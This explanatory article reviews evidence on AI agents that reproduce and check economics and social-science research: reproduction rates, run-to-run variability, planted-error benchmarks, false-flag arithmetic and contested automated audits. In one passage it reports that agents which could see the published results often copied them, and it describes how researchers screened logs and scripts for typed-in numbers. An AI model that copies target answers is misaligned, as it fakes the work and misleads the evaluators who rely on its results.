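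Scores are lower in another test, on 16 papers from 2025. The provisional project page *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* reports that, with the authors' code, GPT-5.5 reproduced 73% of the target results and Claude 70%. Each target averages about three numbers, and one wrong number may fail it, so the 73% is hard to compare with Claude Code's 93.4%, which is a share of single tasks.

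For now, many people will use agents as assistants. Nadgir and colleagues had five evaluators reproduce results from 20 papers, half in machine learning and half in social science, with and without Codex running GPT-5.4. Working by hand took about twice as long as working with the agent. Five of the 25 attempts by hand reached the three-hour limit, but none of the 25 with the agent did. In 19 of the attempts with the agent, it did all the work after the initial setup. In the 2024 trial, ChatGPT had saved teams no time on average. The five evaluators co-wrote the study and knew when they had the agent, which may have affected how hard they worked. The papers also had no independently verified answers, so the experiment measures how fast people worked with the agent but not how often its results were correct.

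## Reproducing results without the authors' code

Rerunning a replication package shows whether the authors' code gives the published numbers, but not whether a reader could get them from the article. To test the latter, researchers give an agent the data and a description of the methods, but not the code, and compare its numbers with the published ones. This is the only check possible for papers whose authors shared data but no code, such as the 24 in SCORE.

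Writing new code can also expose mistakes that a rerun repeats. For example, the bus-pass cleaning script treats people with no wage record as missing. If the article says to give them zero days worked, someone who writes new code from it will keep them and might get 2.3 instead of 3.1. Comparing the two scripts would then reveal the mistake. This only works with the raw wage records, because the final analysis data already contain the missing values.

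A mismatch doesn't prove that the authors made a mistake, because the article may leave out a step or the new code may be wrong. Kubota and colleagues designed their prototype to flag mismatches as possible problems, but they illustrate it with a single case study of a 1996 paper. In larger tests, the causes of mismatches have been hard to tell apart.

### Filling in blank tables

Kohler and colleagues tested agents on 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had classed as fully reproducible. Broken code therefore can't explain an agent's failure to reproduce a result, although some replication packages lack part of the data.

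A language model first reads the article and writes a structured description of the analysis. The description covers the data sources, which observations to exclude, how to construct each variable, and the regression behind each column of each table, but it omits the results. Another step copies the tables and blanks out every number. A model also selects the least processed version of the data files in the package. For the bus-pass study, the agent would get the two raw data files, the rule about people who moved away, and a table with an empty cell where the article prints 3.1.

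The agent then writes a Python script for each table to fill in the blanks. Most of the authors used Stata or R, so an agent that had memorized their code during training would still have had to translate it into Python.

The agents were not allowed to open the article or the original code, or to look for either online. In early trials, they could see the published results and often copied them, as Claude Code did in the benchmark by Alizadeh and colleagues. Kohler and colleagues therefore searched the logs for forbidden files and web addresses, and reran any attempt with a leak. They also had a model look for scripts that printed numbers typed into the code instead of computing them. It rated 293 runs clean and 42 not clean. These 42 had lower grades on average, so typed-in numbers probably did not inflate the reproduction results.

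Finally, an ordinary program compares the tables cell by cell. Most earlier systems for this kind of task used a language model as the judge.

### How close the agents came

In the April version of their study, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) report that the three best agents got the sign of a coefficient right over 85% of the time and produced coefficients within the original 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time. In a later version, they report correct signs 85% to 91% of the time and, for the best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, coefficients within the interval over 80% of the time.

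Both measures are lenient. Guessing that every coefficient is positive would get the sign right 68% of the time. In the bus-pass study, any estimate between 0.7 and 5.5 days would fall within the confidence interval. That interval allows for differences between samples, but the agent uses the same sample as the authors, so a perfect reproduction would give exactly 3.1 days.

The percentages also leave out cells that the agents failed to fill. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode produced 86% of the coefficients it should have. Counting the rest as failures lowers its score to about 78% for the sign and about 70% for the interval.

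On a stricter measure, more than 40% of the coefficients produced by the strongest agents matched the originals exactly after rounding. Kohler and colleagues also graded each number, giving an A if it was within 2% of the original and a B if it was within 20%, and averaged the grades by table. The best agent got an A for about a quarter of the tables and an A or B for about 60%. These agents can usually recover the direction of a finding but are much less reliable at recovering a whole table.

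Some of the largest discrepancies are harmless differences in scale. For example, an agent may report an amount in cents when the article gives it in dollars. The program corrects only some of these differences.

A more serious problem is that the same agent can produce different results each time it runs. Kohler and colleagues had two agents reproduce 20 of the papers three times each. Between two runs of the same agent, estimates of the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error in 25% to 32% of cases. A single mismatch with a published result is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the article. A checker could run the agent several times and investigate only the mismatches that persist.

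### Vague articles and mistaken agents

For each table with discrepancies, another agent compared the original code with the new code and tried to trace each divergence to a source. It identified a source for over three quarters of them. The most common source was an article that left out or misdescribed something in the code, followed by mistakes by the agents. The rest came from missing data or errors in the extracted description, or had no known cause.

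In one paper, the authors did not explain how their data coded political parties. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrats, but the authors' code used 200. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode also used 200 and got closer to the published table. In another paper, the authors reported an F-statistic without stating which version they had used. Claude Code used a Python library's default, but the authors' Stata command used a different formula.

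In one agent error, Codex with GPT-5.4 swapped the "natural" and "controlled" versions of a paper's experiment, so it calculated each set of columns from the wrong participants, although the description it had been given was clear enough to avoid this.

The share of divergences caused by agents' mistakes rather than vague articles is uncertain. Kohler and colleagues had two models judge the same 334 divergences, and GPT-5.4 attributed 33% to the agents while Claude attributed 45%. Human reviewers agreed that 49 of 53 divergences were real, but confirmed the stated source for only 33 of those 49. Two people who reviewed the same 27 divergences agreed on the source in 13, mostly because one chose "unsure" more often.

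The published examples suggest why the labels are unreliable. One table required a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect operates through an intermediate variable. Several agents used a simpler method than the authors did. The judge counted this as an agent error for Claude Code but as an omission in the article for most of the others. The article either described the method or didn't, so some of these labels are probably wrong.

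Both judges blamed the best agent for a smaller share of its divergences than average (16% and 20%). As agents improve, vague articles should account for more of the failures that remain. But better agents also guess missing details correctly more often, as GPT-5.4 did with the party codes, so a successful reproduction doesn't prove that the article was complete. Running several different agents would test the text better, because they are likely to disagree where it is ambiguous.

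The comparison also treats the authors' code as correct. If the authors had confused the two parties, an agent that repeated their mistake would have received the higher grade. Kohler and colleagues stress that a mismatch between text and code does not mean the finding is wrong. Their study doesn't measure how often this kind of test uncovers a real error, because measuring that would require papers with known mistakes. They suggest treating the code as the authoritative record of what the authors did and using agents to check the article against it.

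### One claim from each of 180 studies

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues ran a less detailed test in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 one claim from each of 180 SCORE studies, along with the data and the full article but not the code. Each claim was in plain language, for example that one condition increased an outcome compared with another. The model had to choose an analysis, write the code and report the result, and it did this five times per study. Unlike in the blank-table test, it could see the published numbers, but they told it to calculate the answer from the data.

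To compare results across studies, Holtdirk and colleagues converted them to Cohen's d. For two groups, this is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. In the bus-pass study, the standard deviation of days worked is about 20, so an effect of 3.1 days corresponds to a d of about 0.15.

They averaged d over the five runs and counted an effect as recovered if the average was within 0.05 of the original. For 11 studies, no run gave a usable value. The model recovered the effect in 24% of the other 169, or 50% with a margin of 0.20. In 80% of studies, most of its five runs supported the original conclusion. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 did slightly better on effect sizes (34% and 31%) and about the same on conclusions.

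The 24% is not strictly a reproduction rate, because the original data were unavailable for some of the studies and the model instead analysed data that other researchers had collected for a replication. In a subset of 82 studies, most of which had the original data, the model recovered 40% of the effects, which implies a rate of only about 9% in the other 87.

The match rule is also proportionally looser for small effects than for large ones. For the bus-pass study, it would accept anything from about 2.1 to 4.1 days, a third below or above the published effect. For a study with a d of 1, it would accept a difference of only 5%. Because Holtdirk and colleagues calculated d from test statistics, a match depends on the standard error as well as the coefficient. A model that got exactly 3.1 days but a standard error of 2.0 instead of 1.2 would have a d of about 0.09 and fail.

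Averaging the runs makes the result sensitive to one bad run. If four runs gave 0.15 and the fifth gave 0.60, the average would be 0.24, and the study would count as a failure although four of the five runs were right. The median would avoid this. Holtdirk and colleagues removed 20 of the 6,300 runs because their values were impossibly large. In nine of them, the agent had reported a different statistic, with a value of 15, as a z-score, which converted to a d of about 40,000. Smaller mistakes of the same kind would have stayed in the data.

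### Comparison with human reanalysts

The subset of 82 studies comes from the project in which Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues had hundreds of researchers reanalyse 100 papers, so we can compare the model with people on the same studies.

| Agreement with the original study | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human reanalysts |
|---|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |
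| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |

The model's reanalyses agreed with the original studies at least as often as the human reanalyses did on two of the three measures, and almost as often on the third. With only 82 studies, the 12-point gap in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the gap in conclusions is less likely to be.

Neither gap shows that the model was more accurate, because the model and the researchers had different tasks. The researchers could choose any analysis they considered defensible. In the bus-pass study, someone might reasonably keep the 50 people who moved away and get 1.9 days, which would count as a miss. The model had instructions to test the claim using the article and the data, which may have kept it closer to the authors' analysis. Its effect sizes correlated moderately with the published ones (0.46) but barely with the human reanalysts' (0.11). Matching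 the published result also doesn't show accuracy if that result is wrong.

The 95% agreement on conclusions should be treated with particular caution. Every claim was a finding the original authors had reported, so a program that always answered "support" would agree with them 100% of the time. Adding claims that the data contradict, such as some of the same claims with the direction reversed, would show whether the model can reject a false one. Holtdirk and colleagues tried prompts that asked for either a supportive or a skeptical review, and the share of effects recovered differed by only four percentage points. This suggests that the model was not simply giving the answer that the prompt favored.

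### Why the abstract was almost enough

Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the test with less of each article.

| What the model received | Effect within 0.05 | Effect within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 24% | 50% |
| Article without its methods | 24% | 52% |
| Abstract only | 22% | 46% |

The differences are small enough to be chance. This suggests that the model was not copying its answers from the article. An abstract seldom contains the test statistic the model had to report, so if it had been copying, its score should have fallen sharply without the results section. The model could still have remembered some studies from training, since all of them were published before the training data ended. A test in which the model had to recall effects without seeing the data did not change the main results much.

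More surprisingly, the methods section made no difference. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the model relied mainly on the claim and the dataset. If a file has one column for the bus pass and another for days worked, only a few analyses are obvious, so the model might run the same regression with or without the methods section.

Another explanation is that methods sections often leave out details that determine the exact number, such as the party codes in the blank-table test. The model may also have ignored details that the methods sections did include. Where it had only replication data, even perfect instructions might not have recovered the original effect. Holtdirk and colleagues' results can't separate these explanations. Repeating the comparison with only the original data would rule out the last explanation, and adding the authors' code as a fourth condition would show how much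 better the model does with complete instructions.

Descriptions of methods may still be necessary despite this result, because a whole table needs far more instructions than a single claim, including which controls and which sample belong in each column. But even for whole tables, the evidence that more detail helps is weak. When Kohler and colleagues replaced their structured description with ordinary prose for ten papers, grades fell by about a third of a step, which is no more than the usual variation between runs.

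### Rebuilding finance papers from databases

Finance researchers often use the same commercial databases, which an outsider can license to reproduce results even if the authors share nothing. The largest project of this kind appears to be one by Muravyev (2026). *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reports that Muravyev used a language-model pipeline to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 articles from three finance journals and to re-estimate 1,005 of them on data from after the original study period. It doesn't report how many of the reconstructions matched the published results.

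Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, used Claude agents to reproduce one main estimate from each of 324 finance and accounting papers. All the papers rely on natural experiments, which are events outside the researchers' control that affect some firms and not others, such as a new state law. For 304 of the papers, the agents found no data or code from the authors and had to rebuild the dataset from the article's description.

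An estimate counted as reproduced if it had the published sign, a p-value of at most 0.10, and either a size within 25% of the original or a similarly small absolute difference. Of the 305 estimates for which the authors had claimed an effect and reported a test, 128 (42%) met all three conditions. Another 49 failed only because of the p-value, so the rate would have been 58% without that condition.

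The agents reproduced 15 of the 18 estimates for which they had some of the authors' files (83%), but only 113 of the other 287 (39%). SCORE's analysts got almost the same rate, 38%, for datasets they had to rebuild, although they used a different rule for what counted as a match.

Most of those 18 papers came with code but no data, so the agents still had to rebuild the dataset. Even if all three failures were among these papers, the agents reproduced at least 70% of them. This suggests the code accounts for much of the advantage, probably because it records exactly how the authors put the data together. But the sample is tiny, and authors who post their code may also describe their methods more carefully.

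In 141 of the 163 failures (87%) where Gao and Xiao could compare the number of observations, it differed from the published number by more than 1%. Small differences in which firms and years were included could cause this. Some of the mismatch is unrelated to the article's description, because database companies revise their historical records and the agents used the 2026 versions. For 77 papers, the agents also had to replace at least one data source, but even with the original sources, they reproduced only 45%.

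Gao and Xiao then tested how much the results depend on analysis choices. Agents listed the defensible options for each paper, combined those for the most important choices, and ran a median of 192 versions of the analysis per paper. On average, 25% of the versions gave an effect with the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. Errors in the rebuilt data probably lower this figure, since the average was 41% for estimates that the agents had reproduced and 14% for the rest.

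Among the reproduced estimates, the authors' own analysis supported the claim in 81% of cases under the statistical test that Gao and Xiao's agents chose. The average share of versions that supported the claim was 64% with one analytical choice changed and 47% with three or more changed. In about one paper in six, a single choice could determine whether the claim held.

Authors often leave such choices unexplained. Agents identified the four to six choices in each paper that most threatened its claim, and found no discussion of 42% of them in the text. A reader without the code would have to guess at least some of these, and a wrong guess could change the conclusion as well as slightly alter the estimates.

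## A language-model check of 4,452 economics packages

The agents in the blank-table and finance tests mostly worked without the authors' code. With the code, a language model can check far more articles. Schwartz and colleagues downloaded every available replication package for articles published since 2000 in the five highest-ranked general economics journals: the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. This gave them 4,452 packages, more than eleven times the number of articles in Xu and Yang's study of political science.

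The workflow has a language model try to reproduce the original calculations from each package, then compares the results with the article and any online appendix. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78% of the total).

The workflow then looks for ways to improve and extend the analysis. In 496 articles, it made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or greater accuracy. Some gains came from standard programming practice and others from a better algorithm. In 923 articles, it developed an extension consistent with the article's goals and assumptions. Both tasks require the model to understand the original code, and Schwartz and colleagues use the reproduction step partly to check that it does. A discrepancy in that step may therefore mean that the model misunderstood the code.

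Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which does not endorse the results but sells language models and benefits from evidence that they are useful for research. This conflict of interest matters more for the discrepancies, which take much more work to check, than for the faster calculations, which anyone can verify by timing the old and new code. The September 2026 version of the study describes the workflow as open-source, but it had not yet been released publicly.

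### What a flag can mean

The study's abstract and introduction give the total of 3,460 but don't define a discrepancy, grade the flags by severity or state how many of them people confirmed. Without this information, the total is weak evidence of how many articles have a serious problem.

A count of flagged articles gives equal weight to real problems, harmless differences and the workflow's own mistakes. If the workflow flags the bus-pass article, the code might have given an effect of 2.4 days instead of the published 3.1, which would be a real problem. It might have given a standard error of 1.24 instead of 1.20 because R changed its random sampling, which would be harmless. Or the workflow might have compared the article's estimate for women with the code's estimate for men, in which case the article could be correct.

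The count also includes articles whose only discrepancy is in the appendix, where a mistake is less likely to affect the conclusion. Other audits could miss these discrepancies, which is one reason their much better results can be compatible with the 78%. The Institute for Replication's teams found more than 85% of published claims reproducible in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, but they chose which claims to check. Xu and Yang reproduced 94% of articles with accessible data and working code, but compared only the coefficients in the main regression tables.

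The other 992 articles may still contain errors. The workflow could miss a discrepancy, and a mistake in the code that also affects the published table would produce no discrepancy.

The total number of flags will probably change. Schwartz and colleagues improve the workflow as they learn from individual cases and then apply the improvements to all the articles. Better matching should reduce the total. They had largely finished the computing for numbers in the articles themselves, but not for those in the appendices, and finishing the appendices could increase the total.

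They also had a language model evaluate a sample of the articles, focusing on whether the conclusions were stable. This could help separate serious discrepancies from trivial ones, but it can't replace human checking, because the model doing the evaluation may make the same mistakes as the one that raised the flags. The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the study in the blog post *Merging LLMs and economics research* (2026), predicting that in some cases the paper will become less prominent. He did not discuss whether the flags were accurate.

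A fairly small audit would show roughly what share of the flags are correct. If people checked 200 randomly chosen flagged articles and confirmed a discrepancy in 150 of them, the share of all flagged articles with a real discrepancy would probably be between 69% and 81%. They could also grade the severity of each discrepancy.

### How false flags add up

A checker that is almost always right about individual numbers can still flag most articles, because an article may contain hundreds of numbers and one false mismatch is enough. If a checker wrongly reports a mismatch for a share *e* of correct numbers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags an article with *n* correct numbers is:

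chance of a false flag = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If an article reports 300 numbers, all correct, and the checker has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the probability that the article gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%.

| Numbers checked | 0.1% false mismatches | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 300 | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | nearly 100% |

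The 78% in this table is an illustration, not an estimate of the false-flag rate in Schwartz and colleagues' study. It happens to equal the share of articles they flagged, but other plausible inputs give very different results. A checker that never made a mistake would also flag about 78% of articles with 300 numbers if 0.5% of published numbers were wrong. It is therefore impossible to tell from the share of flagged articles alone whether the flags come from checker errors or real mismatches.

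The assumption that errors are independent also matters a great deal. A checker that reads the wrong column of a table will usually get every number in that column wrong. Suppose the 300 numbers come in 30 columns of ten, and the checker misreads 0.5% of columns. It still gets 0.5% of the numbers wrong on average, but its mistakes are concentrated in fewer articles, so it flags only 14% of flawless articles.

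False mismatches can also come from code that a language model wrote or changed. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, compared agents with chatbots on econometric programming tasks. The agents eliminated almost all failures in which a script stopped or did not return every result, but only about half of those in which it ran and returned a wrong value. Most of the agents' remaining failures therefore produced no warning. In an audit, such a wrong value would look like an error in the article.

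Reporting mismatches per thousand numbers checked would help, because this rate does not automatically rise with the length of the article. An auditor could also require a second, independent run to find the same mismatch before flagging it. If each run had a 0.5% chance of a false mismatch and the mistakes were unrelated, both runs would wrongly flag the same number only 0.0025% of the time, and fewer than 1% of flawless articles with 300 numbers would get a flag. In practice, two runs of the same model will often make the same mistake, so the improvement would be smaller.

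### Removing one unit of data

Schwartz and colleagues also tested how much results depend on a single unit of data, such as one person, firm or country. Giordano and co-authors had proposed this kind of test and tried it on nine articles. Schwartz and colleagues applied it to 1,908 articles and found that in 963 (50%), removing one unit changed a reported point estimate by more than 100%, meaning that the estimate either more than doubled or changed sign.

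Removing a unit is a robustness check, because it only tests how much the estimate depends on that unit. The result is not a reproduction failure, since all 963 articles could reproduce exactly from the full data.

The result also sounds more alarming than it is, because a small absolute change can move an estimate close to zero by more than 100%. Suppose the bus-pass researchers also compare how many days the two groups worked in the six months before the lottery. The lottery was random, so the difference should be near zero, and they report 0.1 days. One of the 575 people with a pass had worked 80 days more than the group's average. Removing this person lowers the group's average by about 0.14 days, so the difference becomes −0.04. The estimate has changed by about 140%, but the change is much smaller than the standard error of about 1.2 days. If the same person was just as far above average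 after the lottery, removing them would lower the main effect only from 3.1 to about 3.0.

The test checks whether removing any one unit greatly changes an estimate. An article with more estimates is more likely to have at least one that changes by more than 100%, so longer articles are at a disadvantage, as they are with discrepancies.

A single unit can matter for good reasons too. In a comparison of 30 countries, one country with unusual data might account for most of the published effect, and readers should know that. But the 100% threshold can miss such cases. In Rueda's study of vote buying, removing one municipality changed an estimate from −5.644 to about −2.0, a change of 65%, which is below the threshold but large for anyone using the estimate. Reporting how often one unit changes the sign or statistical significance of an article's main estimate would be more informative.

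### Testing the checkers with known errors

How far to trust an automated flag depends on the checker's recall (the share of real errors it finds) and its precision (the share of its reports that are real errors). In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tried to measure both for papers that evaluate policies, such as a tax or a subsidy.

They needed such a checker for their own project, Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), in which AI wrote 1,000 empirical economics papers between January and April 2026. Having skilled people review them all would have cost too much, so the researchers developed CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), a list of the types of error a policy evaluation can contain, and built a benchmark based on it.

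The main test measures how often a checker finds the single known error in a paper, and another test uses papers with two errors. The researchers presumably planted these errors, since it would be hard to collect real papers known to contain exactly one error. In the bus-pass article, for instance, someone could change the p-value from 0.01 to 0.10 and nothing else. A good checker would catch this because an effect of 3.1 with a standard error of 1.2 implies a p-value of about 0.01.

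In early 2025, the first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to reach 99%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 80 combinations of models and settings, so they can compare cost as well as recall.

Checking has also become much cheaper. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year, and the lowest cost of finding 20% fell by a factor of more than 400 in eight months. These figures don't show how much it costs to find 99% of the errors, which a journal would care about more. Combinations of several models, mostly with open weights, gave good recall for their cost.

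The benchmark measures only whether checkers find the types of error on the CRED list, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim that the list is complete. They also found that recall falls when a paper contains more than one error. This is a serious limitation because a flawed paper may well contain several. For example, if recall fell to 80% per error, a checker would find all five errors in a paper only about a third of the time.

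The checkers' confidence scores are not reliable enough to be used to decide which papers a person needs to review. Nadgir and colleagues found the same problem with agents that reproduce results.

### Why precision is harder to measure

Researchers can use planted errors to measure a checker's recall, because they know what it should find, but planted errors alone are not enough to measure precision. If the checker reports something other than a planted error, it may have raised a false alarm or found a real mistake that was already in the paper. Someone has to examine each report to find out which, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether the reports were valid.

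They measured precision for Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose a model for this test. The 99% recall comes from the newer Codex 5.6 Sol, so it is unclear whether any one model has both 99% recall and good precision. High recall alone is not very useful, since a checker that reports ten problems in every paper could find 99 of 100 planted errors even if 90% of its reports were wrong.

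Requiring two checkers to accept a result can make acceptance more reliable, but it can also mean that more correct results are rejected. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether automated methods could tell which numbers in AI-written papers were traceable to the underlying results. A checker based on Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 97% of the traceable numbers, and 91 of the 102 numbers it accepted were traceable (89%). When a stricter checker also had to accept each number, 51 of the 52 accepted numbers were traceable, but these were only 54% of all the traceable numbers.

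These figures measure how well the checkers recognise correct numbers, not the precision and recall of their error reports. The same trade-off would apply to error reports, because a journal that flagged only the problems on which two checkers agreed would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real errors.

### From AI-written papers to published ones

A high score on planted errors may overstate how well a checker would do with published articles, because planted errors often contradict something else in the paper, like the p-value of 0.10 above. A real error may not create any such contradiction. In the bus-pass study, for example, the article and the code agree on 3.1 even if the cleaning script mishandles missing wage records.

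Two tests with real errors were less encouraging, though neither involved empirical social science. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compared two automated checkers on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even with eight attempts, both checkers missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several other problems per paper, though some of these may have been real errors that the authors had not noticed.

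In the other test, Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University, asked several models to check four published papers in economic theory, each containing an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers are a very small sample, and both tests came out before Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% on CRED, so current models would probably do better. Checking a proof also differs from checking data and code. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a model that finds 99% of planted errors would find 99% of real ones.

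Precision may also be lower for published articles, because they seem to contain fewer serious errors. An automated check of the 1,000 APE papers found errors in every paper and severe errors in 842, some of which invalidated headline results. *The Economist* and Refine, a firm that checks research, examined a random sample of 100 articles accepted by economics' top five journals in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed the articles, and a person looked over them for serious errors. One article in ten had at least one grave error, according to *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026).

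If a checker found 99% of papers with a serious error and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, about 834 of its flags among the APE papers would be right and 16 wrong, a precision of 98%. Among 100 published articles, ten of them with serious errors, it would correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag nine, a precision of a little over 50%. Precision is lower for the published articles because fewer of them have serious errors, so false alarms make up more of the flags, even though the checker is equally good in both cases. This example treats the two groups' error rates as comparable, but they come from different methods, and *The Economist* warns that they are not directly comparable.

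The Refine review also suggests that the number of flags can greatly exaggerate the number of serious problems. It raised 4,158 issues in 100 articles, or about 42 per article, yet 90 of the articles had no grave error. Many of the issues concerned interpretation or inconsistencies between the tables and the text. The articles came from the same five journals in which Schwartz and colleagues flagged 78% of articles. The two checks looked for different things, and Refine covered only very recent articles, so the 10% of articles with a grave error is not an estimate of the share of the 3,460 flagged articles that have one. It does make it plausible that most of them do not.

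### Publishing flags that nobody else can check

The accuracy of automated flags is already publicly disputed. In October 2026, an anonymous author published an AI audit of 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists at the University of California, Berkeley. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper separately, and a third agent tried to refute the problems they reported. In *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, Cowen (2026) relayed the audit's count of 2,035 problems, of which the agents rated 147 (7%) serious enough to change a headline number.

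The third agent may have removed many false alarms, but the audit gives no independent evidence of how many remained. It also covered only work by these two economists, so it can't show whether their papers contain more errors than other people's.

Kelkar (2026) reports in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that the audit's author shared no data or code that would let others check it. Zucman called Cowen's promotion of the audit a "hit job". The Institute for Replication gives authors a chance to respond before publishing the results. An auditor could do the same even with thousands of flagged articles, by sending authors the published number, the recomputed number and the code that produced it. Authors could then often tell quickly whether the mistake was theirs.
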